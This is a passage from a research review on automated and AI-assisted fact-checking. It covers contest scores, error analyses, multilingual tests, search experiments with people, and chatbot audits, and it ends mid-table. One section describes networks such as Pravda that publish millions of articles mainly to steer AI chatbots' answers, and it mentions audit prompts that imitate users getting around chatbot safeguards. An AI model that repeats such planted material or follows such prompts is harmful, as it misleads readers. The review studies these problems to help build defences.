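The 2026 contest, AVerImaTeC, used claims that combine text with an image, such as an old photograph presented as a new one. It allowed commercial models and live searches. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* reports that the winner, again from the HUMANE team, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 54.5% on 352 claims. A program using Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.7% and one using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 34.7%. The two programs known to rely on small open-weight models scored 25.6% and 23.6%, and the baseline scored 11.4%.

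These figures are not directly comparable with the 33.2% of 2025, because the claims were different and the evidence needed a recall of only 0.3 instead of 0.5. Still, the gap between commercial and small models within the contest is large. Part of the winner's success came from downloading pages better. Some pages in the supplied collection were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, so the team fetched them again with software that controls a real browser. This added 24.4% more text about the written part of the claims.

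Stronger models still did poorly on unsettled claims. The winning program got none of the "not enough evidence" claims right. The baseline did best on these, with 19%, or about 4 of 21. The winner got 29% of the claims with conflicting evidence right, but that was only 2 of 7, and every other program got none.

Newer models have since replaced those in the contest, and a better model may well raise the total score, but the present method of grading evidence will make the improvement hard to measure. When two people rated the same evidence for coverage, their ratings had a correlation of 0.50, while the automatic grader's correlation with people was only 0.31. For the winner's evidence it was 0.06, apparently because that team submitted only text and the grader sometimes required the claim's picture. The human raters often thought the text was sufficient.

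### Finding evidence and using it

A program can fail to find the evidence or misjudge what it finds, and a total score does not distinguish these errors. The November 2026 study by Pavlíček and colleagues separates them. They tested 293 claims with Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. Of these claims, 100 came from AVeriTeC and 193 from FEVER, the Wikipedia-based collection, and FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to cause errors in fact-checking programs.

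The program checked every claim twice. In the first round it searched small stores that held only the evidence selected by annotators: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten question-and-answer items for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search would succeed on stores this small, so errors in this round must come from later steps. In the second round it searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, or an archive of about 730 web documents for each AVeriTeC claim. Both rounds used the same model and the same limit of eight passages.

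In the small stores, 228 claims had evidence to find, and a single search gave the model all of it for 226 of them. The program still got 78 of the 293 verdicts wrong. The table shows where the errors arose in each round.

| What went wrong | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Reference evidence was missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| Search did not find the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| Program dropped the evidence when choosing eight passages | 2 | 3 |
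| Program failed to finish | 4 | 2 |
| Evidence reached the model, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Wikipedia could not settle the claim, but the program did not say so | 16 | 51 |
| Not classified | 0 | 1 |
| All errors | 78 | 142 |

#### The Labor Day claim

A program can find the right evidence, classify it correctly and still give the wrong verdict. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The model's written reasoning and its label for the sentence both treated the claim as refuted, but its final verdict was "supported".

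The program then applied a safety rule that allows a verdict of "supported" only if the model has marked at least one passage as supporting with a confidence of 0.6 or more. No passage met this requirement, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". The rule correctly detected that the verdict contradicted the model's marks, but it could only withdraw the verdict, not use those marks to correct it.

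The same contradiction affected five claims in the small stores, and in all five the marks on the passages would have given the right verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten models, eight of them produced a total of 27 such contradictions, and the marks gave the right verdict in 19. A news-checking system that showed readers the sentence about Labor Day would have avoided the problem, because they would not have needed a verdict field.

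#### Verdicts lost to caution

In the small stores, the program answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a clear answer, and the model had received all the evidence for 33 of them. The model reached no verdict on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it reached a verdict that one of the safety rules overturned.

Besides following the rule in the Labor Day case, the program could call a claim "supported" only if it had evidence for the whole claim, and could report a conflict only if it had passages on both sides. If a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", the model had to confirm that the evidence established who spoke, what they said and when.

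This last rule did the most harm. It withdrew ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It also applied to claims that quoted nobody, including "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)", because the program mistook "states" for a verb. On AVeriTeC the rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than the program would have got by always answering "refuted".

When the model itself answered "not enough information", it was often because it required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. For example, it did not conclude that a film described as science fiction was not a horror film. In four cases the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fabricated news site, but the model answered that this did not show whether the event had happened. In four others it did not take a simple step, such as dividing one figure by another to check a percentage. Pavlíček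 and colleagues sorted these cases with help from an AI model, so the categories are tentative. Most readers could take these steps themselves if the system showed them the evidence along with the verdict.

#### What changed with the full stores

With a single search of the full stores, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC.

Accuracy on the two Wikipedia collections fell when the program searched all of Wikipedia instead of the small stores. On claims that Wikipedia could settle, the program made 27 errors in each round. Nearly all the loss came from the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". With the small stores, the program labelled 49 of these correctly, though for many of them the stores held nothing on the subject that could mislead it. With all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the subject and usually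 gave a firm verdict, so only 14 were still correct. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of those firm verdicts were justified. If most were not, the result suggests that plenty of related material can lead a news-checking model to give firm verdicts without enough evidence.

Search was a bigger problem on AVeriTeC. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 claims. The archive contained every cited page for only 39 of these claims, and the model received every cited page for only 6. Other pages could have held the same information, so a missing page does not prove that the search caused the error. The comparison also changed both the size and the content of the stores, since the small ones held the annotators' short answers and the full ones held raw web text.

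Other limits affect the exact figures more than the main finding. Pavlíček and colleagues had used all 293 claims while developing the program, and they relied on one small model. When they repeated the full-store test, 32 verdicts changed, although the model had received the same evidence for all but one claim. Small differences between programs' scores in such tests may therefore be due to chance.

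### Larger models and repeated votes

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models judge good evidence more accurately, using 300 AVeriTeC claims and no searching. They gave every model the annotators' evidence for each claim, mixed with items written for other claims. The sample included more unsettled claims than usual, so the results are not comparable with contest scores.

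The 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156. The larger models in the study left claims undecided far more often, and the verdicts they did give were no more accurate. Running the small model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196.

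They also tried a procedure called a Tribunal. One role proposes quotations for or against the claim, and a second looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. An auditor then judges each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to help, and ordinary code computes the verdict. Alone, the Tribunal was right on only 153 to 164 claims because it abstained on almost half. Using its verdict where it reached one and the small model's verdict otherwise raised the total to 195, at about the same cost as the five votes.

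In a further test, the researchers removed the annotators' evidence and left only the items about other claims. The models and the Tribunal still gave a firm verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct answers from memory, but the evidence shown could not have supported them.

Putta and colleagues also found that using a larger model helped little. On the same 100 claims, their program scored 75% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 76% with one eight times as large. Written reasoning mattered much more, as the small model's accuracy fell to 54% without it. All of these models are fairly small, so the results do not show how today's largest would perform.

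### Languages and topics

The widest comparison of languages is by Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*. They gave five language models 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and asked for "true", "false" or "no verdict", with no search. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The accuracy figure can only refer to claims it decided, so it was right on about 42% of the whole set:

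$$(1-0.43)\times 0.733\approx 0.42$$

Their detailed breakdown covers the older GPT-3.5, which had an error rate of 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German but 41.9% in Polish, 46.0% in Arabic and 49.9% in Serbian. Fact-checkers in different countries choose different claims, which could explain some of the gap. But claims in Arabic and Polish were still harder than English ones after the researchers allowed for topic, age and type of claim. By topic, errors ranged from 21.9% for health and pandemics to 37.1% for the economy and the environment.

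All five models had higher error rates on claims worded as plain facts (41.2% overall) than on claims worded as opinions (21.3%). The researchers suspect that models rely partly on tone and plausibility, which would make false statements in neutral language harder to catch. The models had no evidence to consult, so these figures apply to cases where a system's search finds nothing.

Small models check claims less accurately in some languages than in others, even when they have good evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested two small models on 190 claims in each of four languages. Each claim came with a professional fact-check from which another model had removed the conclusion. The table shows the reported accuracy before and after a program translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English.

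| Language of the claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation closed much of the gap for Llama and less of it for Qwen. The test treated "refuted" as the only correct answer, so these percentages largely show how often each model gives that answer. A model that answers "not enough evidence" more often in Romanian would look less accurate even if that answer were reasonable. The claims also differed across the four languages.

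### How the test affects the score

The same model can appear more or less accurate depending on what it receives with the claim and which claims are counted. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, examined this with 1,913 Japanese claims taken from eleven language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Checking these claims is similar to checking a summary before a reader sees it.

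Researchers in one study marked whether each claim answered the question directly or only added detail. For the question of whether an ambulance is free in Japan, the false claim that calling one normally costs money is a direct answer, while the claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is supplementary. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, and all six models tested checked these less accurately than the supplementary ones. Average accuracy over all claims therefore overstates how well a program checks the claims readers care about most.

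Scores also fell when the models had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. When models had to choose the source themselves rather than read a given passage, the gap between the best and worst models tripled. Adding the original question and the full answer around a claim lowered the scores of all four open-weight models. About 46% of the questions had answers that can change over time, and telling models which date to judge the claim for changed the scores of some but not others.

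Annotators labelled 29% of the 1,913 claims "not enough information", even though the search had found at least one page from an approved site for all but two of them.

Changing the evidence had the largest effect. Shah deleted, replaced or altered sentences in the English fact-checks and reran the two models. Deleting 40% of the sentences most similar to the claim reduced Llama's accuracy from 80.0% to 55.8%. Changing details in 40% of them instead reduced it to 22.1%, and changing details in 70% reduced it to 16.8%.

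## What happens when the reports found are false or planted?

Shah altered the evidence, but a search of the open web can return bad evidence that nobody has altered, and it does so more often when the story is false.

### Why false stories lead to poor sources

Reliable outlets rarely cover an invented event, so many of the pages about it come from sites that made it up or believed it. Low-quality sites also reuse one another's stories, and a fact-check may take days or weeks to appear. Researchers call the result a data void, a subject on which a search engine finds plenty of support from poor sources and little from good ones.

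Searching with a false story's own wording can lead a reader to unreliable sites. In 2021 an American article claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates would cause an "engineered famine". Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, recorded the Google results of people who tried to check it. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so including it in a search favoured the sites that did.

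The same thing happened with the other false articles in that experiment. When people pasted in the headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site among the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of those results were the original article, but with it excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%.

Searching for the headline itself worked best in the VERITAS-NLI test, where the false headlines were altered true ones and so matched mainstream coverage. A program can't determine in advance whether a headline is of this kind, so it could search for both the headline and a neutral version that keeps the names, places and dates but drops loaded phrases.

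### Reliable sites that shut out AI crawlers

Even when good reports exist, the program may not be able to open them. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (automated programs that visit web pages) they want to keep out. Crawlers can ignore the file, though those run by the main AI companies mostly obey it.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using classifications from the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023.

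Some of these crawlers collect text for training models, and others fetch pages while a user waits for an answer. Only the second kind matters directly to a news-checking system. Among nearly 100 of the largest British and American news sites, 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one that fetches pages live (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI*). The BBC, *The New York Times* and the Associated Press blocked every crawler in the analysis, while Fox News, GB News, *The Independent* and Politico blocked none.

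Smaller publishers appear to block AI crawlers less. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count by a news industry standards body, covers 504 publishers, about half of which block none. OpenAI's training crawler is blocked by 38% of the sites, but only 25% block the one that fetches pages for ChatGPT users.

The effect on the answers readers get is harder to judge. Blocked articles can still reach an assistant through a search engine's snippets or through sites that reprint them, and Google's AI summaries use pages collected by its ordinary search crawler. Some sites refuse crawlers at the server, whatever their robots.txt file contains. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues imitated Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of both the reputable and the misinformation sites blocked it. They did not measure what AI systems had collected. A news-checking system can at least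 list the outlets it could not open, so that readers don't assume those outlets had no report.

### Five experiments on searching

Aslett and colleagues tested whether searching helps people judge news in five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. They chose popular articles, usually within a day of publication, from mainstream and low-quality sites across the political spectrum. Nobody had yet published fact-checks of these articles, so the researchers hired six professional fact-checkers to rate them. They then used the most common rating to classify each article as true, false or misleading, or undetermined.

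In the first experiment, researchers encouraged one randomly chosen group to search online before rating the articles. This group rated roughly 36% of the false articles true, compared with roughly 30% in the group that was not encouraged to search. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%.

In the second, third and fourth experiments, people rated an article, searched and then rated it again. The second used new articles, and the third gave the same articles to different people three to six months later, when more fact-checks could have appeared. The fourth used only articles about COVID-19. The fifth again compared separate groups. One group had to search Google, and a browser extension recorded the results.

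The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of articles rated true. The last column is the rise for true articles minus the rise for false ones, a rough measure of the change in discernment.

| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
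| 3. Same people before and after, articles months old | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Same people before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated a false article as false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way.

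The effect on discernment is less clear, because searching usually raised belief in true articles too. Discernment rose in the two experiments with separate groups and fell in the three that asked the same people twice. Aslett and colleagues did not test these changes, and the rises for true articles in the second and fourth experiments were small enough to be due to chance. The safest reading is that searching made people more inclined to believe whatever they were checking.

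Searching raised belief most for true articles from low-quality sites, by between 8 and 23 points. For true articles from mainstream sites, the change ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 9. Belief in those articles had less room to rise, since 65% to 80% of people already believed them without searching. People may also have treated any other coverage of an unfamiliar site's story as confirmation, which would raise belief in true and false stories alike.

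#### The quality of the results

In the fifth experiment, the researchers compared people's beliefs with the pages Google had shown them. They used scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100, and counted sites below 60 as unreliable. At least one such site appeared in the results for 38% of people checking a false article and 15% of those checking a true one.

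Searchers believed false articles more than non-searchers did when at least a tenth of their results came from unreliable sites. When all ten results scored above 85, the two groups believed false articles equally often, so good results removed the harm but did not make searchers better at rejecting false articles.

This comparison can't prove that the poor results caused the false beliefs, because people chose their own search terms. Those with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline and to see unreliable sites, and they may have been easier to mislead anyway.

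The labels were also uncertain. The fact-checkers' agreement scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers repeated the analysis using only articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. Searching still raised belief in false articles, but in two of the four experiments in that analysis the rise was no longer statistically significant.

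### Searches that corrected a false belief

Searching had the opposite effect in Japan. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, asked people to check a false claim that Zainichi Koreans, long-term Korean residents of Japan, made up more than 20% of welfare recipients. The true figure was about 1.7%. Participants searched for five to ten minutes, while a comparison group looked up an unrelated claim about online shopping.

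The welfare claim was believed by 37.9% of the comparison group and 25.6% of those who had looked it up. Searching reduced belief only among people who disliked South Korea, whose dislike made them more likely to believe the claim. Belief in this group fell from 50% to 26%, while among people with warmer feelings it stayed at about a quarter. But searching also made participants feel slightly colder towards South Koreans, perhaps because even pages refuting the claim repeated hostile material.

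Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found a similar benefit in Switzerland. They showed 106 people one of three videos containing false or distorted claims about COVID-19 vaccines, then let them search for as long as they liked while an eye tracker recorded what they read. Attitudes to vaccination improved after the search, whatever people had believed beforehand, and participants rarely opened misleading pages. Because everyone searched, some of the improvement could have come from the video's influence wearing off.

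The difference between these results and those of Aslett and colleagues seems to depend more on whether reliable pages dealt with the exact claim than on the story's age or subject. Belief in false articles rose in the American experiments even months after publication and even when the subject was COVID-19. Japan publishes welfare statistics that settle the question, and by November 2021 there was a lot of official information about the vaccines. Readers of a new article about an "engineered famine" had no such information to check it against. Effort may matter too, since the Japanese participants spent at least five minutes on a single sentence and were told to continue until they were confident.

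A news-checking system should show readers whether any of the reliable pages it finds addresses the claim itself, since pages on the general subject are not enough.

### Sites built for AI systems to find

Data voids can arise by accident, but people also fill them deliberately. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project. NewsGuard concluded that the network mainly aimed to influence AI chatbots' answers, reaching readers only indirectly.

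Some planted sites imitate real newspapers. An earlier NewsGuard audit, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, covered false stories from 167 websites, including a "Boston Times" and a "Flagstaff Post". Chatbots failed to recognise such sites as Russian propaganda fronts and repeated some of their stories. A reader who saw only a site's name in a citation could easily make the same mistake.

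Live web search made chatbots more useful but also exposed them to false and planted reports. In August 2024 they declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions. A year later they declined none, and 35% of their answers contained false claims, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. That figure probably overstates the risk to someone honestly checking a story, because it may include prompts that imitate a user trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A third of the prompts in NewsGuard's audit of pro-China claims were of this kind.

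It is also hard to trace a particular error to a particular network, because a chatbot that repeats a false story may have found it on a planted site, on social media or in an outlet that fell for it. Citations are better evidence. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network in March 2025, then began citing its posts on VK, a Russian social media site.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of chatbot responses about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The figure shows how often readers meet such sources, but it is weak evidence of how often they are misled, because an answer can cite a source without endorsing it. For example, an answer that quotes a Kremlin outlet to explain Russia's position may be sound.

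### Chatbots compared with search engines

The most useful recent test compared chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a second question that assumed it had and asked why.

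In July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, assessed the premise or sources accurately and reached the right conclusion.

Chatbots debunked the false stories roughly three quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

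Chatbots also failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. This standard is lenient, because a page with one good link passed even though a reader might open a bad one.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked the story in most cases, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, while Bing showed one for fewer than half.

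Source quality seems to have mattered here, as it did for human searchers. Claude's answers were more likely to cite state-aligned sources when they failed to debunk a story. Morgan Wack, whose work on Grok appears earlier, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

This test is too small to rank the six chatbots. It also contained no true stories, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore show how well the chatbots resisted false stories, but not whether they could tell false stories from true ones. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still offered useful context and links.

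The questions were also all in English. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which language models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese. The choice of model also matters. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026).

### Before and after a fact-check appears

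Full Fact published a less encouraging analysis in the same month. Since February its reporters had written a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, once just before publishing the fact-check and again afterwards. Over five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned a picture or video. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. Grok mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for a missile strike on Tel Aviv. Searching for other reports helps little in the first hours after a picture like this appears.

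Publishing a fact-check often corrected the models' answers. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then got it right. But two Gemini models continued to present a fake photograph of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as genuine, even though another Gemini model and Grok found and used the fact-check. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

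An automated system can answer a question correctly and still pass on planted material. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William criticising the mayor of London, but it falsely added that King Charles had done something similar and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate or compared with NPR's three quarters. The tests also differed in that Full Fact asked mostly about new images, while some of NPR's stories were months old and more likely to have been debunked.

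Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated models through a service for developers, and said its public website consistently debunked the same claims. That retest took place after Full Fact had contacted Google, when the fact-checks were already online, so it doesn't show what a reader would have seen on the first day. OpenAI objected that the chatbots had received links to social media posts and not the pictures themselves. This may explain some of the errors, but many readers would also paste in a link.

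### Approved sources and blocklists

A program can keep out planted sites such as the "Boston Times" by searching only approved outlets, as the Fraunhofer system does with its six.

Excluding low-quality sites can remove many true stories. In the first experiment by Aslett and colleagues, participants gave 2,782 ratings to true articles from low-quality sites and 2,275 to false articles from sites of any kind, so removing the low-quality sites would have removed more true stories than false ones. The loss is small when a mainstream outlet has the same story, but serious when the excluded site was the only one to report it.

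Limiting these systems to a short list of large English-language outlets would exclude small and foreign sources most. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish, which a chatbot found and summarised. Grok cited the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh in some of its answers about the 2026 Middle East conflict, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). A system limited to the large outlets would have missed both sources. In a country where the government controls the main newspapers, such a list could also exclude the independent reporters who contradict them.

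If most outlets on an approved list block the program's crawler, a well-covered story will look like one that nobody else has reported.

A blocklist removes only known bad sites, so it loses far fewer true reports. But the same material can return from an address that is not on the list, as happened when Copilot switched from Pravda's website to its VK posts.

### Ratings and weights

Ratings allow finer distinctions than a list. A system could show a site's NewsGuard score or use it to rank results. But a score applies to the publisher as a whole, and an unreliable publisher can be right about a particular event. The ratings also depend on human judgement. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues note that Media Bias/Fact Check concentrates on English-language sites.

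New sites are the hardest case because they have no rating yet. A system that treats unrated sites as unreliable penalises genuine new local papers, while one that treats them as average lets in newly planted sites.

ClaimVerif's weighted vote used ratings of this kind. In a simplified version, if report *i* has weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when it supports the claim and 0 when it disputes it, the weighted share of support is

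$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If, with invented weights, one strong outlet weighted 0.9 disputes a false claim and three poor sites in a planted network, weighted 0.2 each, support it, support is 0.6/1.5, or 40%, and the strong outlet outweighs the network. If the network adds seven more such sites, support rises to 2.0/2.9, or 69%, and the network outweighs the strong outlet. Weighting slows a planted network but doesn't stop it, because new sites cost little to set up.

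The remedy is to group copies and sites with the same owner, using the methods for detecting copied reports, and count each group once. Ten planted sites in one group would then have a combined weight of 0.2, which would lower support to 0.2/1.1, or 18%. The grouping must also catch reworded copies.

Weighting sources can also work against an honest outlet that is in the minority. If a small local paper with a weight of 0.2 exposes a scandal and three national outlets print the official denial, the denial will have the higher weighted total. Readers can't notice this if the system hides the weights.

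### Naming the publisher

The system can instead keep every source and tell the reader who is behind a doubtful report. In NPR's test, when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Such a warning is more useful than a score because it gives the reader a specific reason for doubt.

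A summary helps readers judge a false report only if the program identifies the publisher correctly and readers see the information they need in time. Meta AI failed at both with a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian sites had spread. Meta AI repeated the claim in detail and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

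A system could reduce false attributions by searching the named outlet's own website before crediting it with a story. It can also show the publisher's identity beside each link and state any doubt about the source before summarising the report. Both steps take time and screen space. A wrong label could also unfairly damage an honest outlet, so each label should link to the evidence for it.

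## Do readers judge claims better with such a system?

Naming a publisher or summarising both sides of a story is useful only if it helps readers judge the story better. Researchers test this by having two groups judge the same claims, one with help and one without, and comparing their answers with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Most of these experiments tested automatic fact-checkers, which give a verdict, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that don't.

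### Fact-checking briefs

Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, came closest to testing a news-checking system. They gave people a search bar and background on a claim, but no verdict, and asked them to decide whether the claim was true.

One study compared three kinds of brief. One example claim was that Social Security, the US state pension, was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where President Franklin Roosevelt got the idea. A passage brief shows the Wikipedia text closest in meaning to the whole claim, which here described a rival pension plan of the 1930s and arguments over funding. An entity brief shows the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia page on each person or thing the claim names, so the reader learned that Roosevelt was the 32nd president. A question-and-answer brief splits the claim into questions. For "Who invented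 social security?", the answer named the Wisconsin political scientists who developed the 1934 proposal.

To build a program that writes question-and-answer briefs, Fan and colleagues first collected examples from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Some read a published fact-check and wrote two to five questions retracing the fact-checker's steps. Others searched the web for the answers, with fact-checking sites blocked. This produced 21,168 questions about 6,897 claims.

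The researchers then used the examples to train two copies of BART, a language model from 2019. The first copy writes questions one at a time, based on the claim, who made it and the questions already written. The program searches the web for each question and opens the top result, and the second copy writes an answer from that page.

Readers still have to reason from the answers. One claim in the collection was that close to 80% of rulings by the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, are overturned. The human-written brief gave a median reversal rate of about 70% for all the federal circuits, and a rate of 2.5 cases per thousand for the Ninth Circuit, which it called by far the highest in the country. The first figure presumably covers only the few cases that the Supreme Court agreed to hear, and the second covers all the Ninth Circuit's decisions, but the brief did not explain this.

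In the main test, crowdworkers judged 500 claims as true, false or in between and explained their judgements in at least 20 words. Compared with the search bar alone, question-and-answer briefs raised their accuracy by 10% and cut the average time per claim from 8.8 minutes to about 7. Entity briefs also helped, but passage briefs did no better than the search bar.

In a smaller test, volunteer graduate students judged 100 claims. Question-and-answer briefs raised their accuracy by 4% and cut the time they took by about 20%. The students spent twice as long on each claim as the crowdworkers and were more accurate even without a brief, so they had less to gain.

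Briefs written by people helped readers more than briefs written by the program. But the people had read the professional fact-check first, so they knew which facts decided the claim and asked about those. Nobody could do that for a story that no one has checked, so the program's briefs better indicate what readers of new stories would get. A program using a current language model would probably write better briefs, because BART was much weaker and this program read only one page per question.

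About 45% of the crowdworkers who received a human-written brief never used the search bar, and they were less accurate than those who did. They may have been less careful to begin with. Still, the brief seems to have made many readers confident enough not to search, which is dangerous when a brief is wrong or incomplete.

### Help from a general chatbot

*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, helps people check claims in Chinese. The 48 participants were 12 people at each of four levels of education, from elementary school to master's degree. At each level, three people judged the claims alone, three used the search engine Baidu, three used GPT-4o, and three used GPT-4o with web search.

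Everyone judged 140 claims. Half dated from before November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, and half from later. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the newer claims for each level of education, with averages for both halves.

| Help | Elementary school | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's | Average, newer claims | Average, older claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
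| None | 61.7 | 66.3 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| Baidu | 72.3 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 76.7 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 81.9 | 84.5 |

Every kind of help raised accuracy by about ten points or more on average. GPT-4o without web search beat Baidu by 4.5 points on the older claims but by only one point on the newer ones, which its training could not have covered. A chatbot without web search probably has little advantage over an ordinary search engine on breaking news, which is more like the newer claims.

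GPT-4o alone correctly judged 78% of the older claims and 71% of the newer ones. Elementary school participants who used it scored 79.3% on the older claims, so they may have done little more than accept its answers. Master's students scored 85.0%, so they must have rejected some of the model's mistakes.

Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o consistently helped more than web search, but web search did better in two of their eight comparisons, by a point or less. With three people in each group, one unusually careful or careless participant could shift a result by several points, so only the large gap between help and no help is reliable. The results also combine true and false claims, so they do not show whether people got better at telling them apart or just became more suspicious.

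### When the help is unsure or wrong

Fact-checks that are often right do not always help readers tell true claims from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment run in March 2023 with ChatGPT 3.5, an early model that had no web search. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans chosen to match the population. About half the participants rated whether they believed each headline, and the rest rated whether they would share it. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw ChatGPT's answers, a third could click to see those answers, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people.

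ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, perhaps because many were too recent for its training data. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. The table shows how seeing its answers changed readers' belief in the headlines.

| Headline and ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
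|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | No clear change |
| True, unsure | 13 | No clear change |
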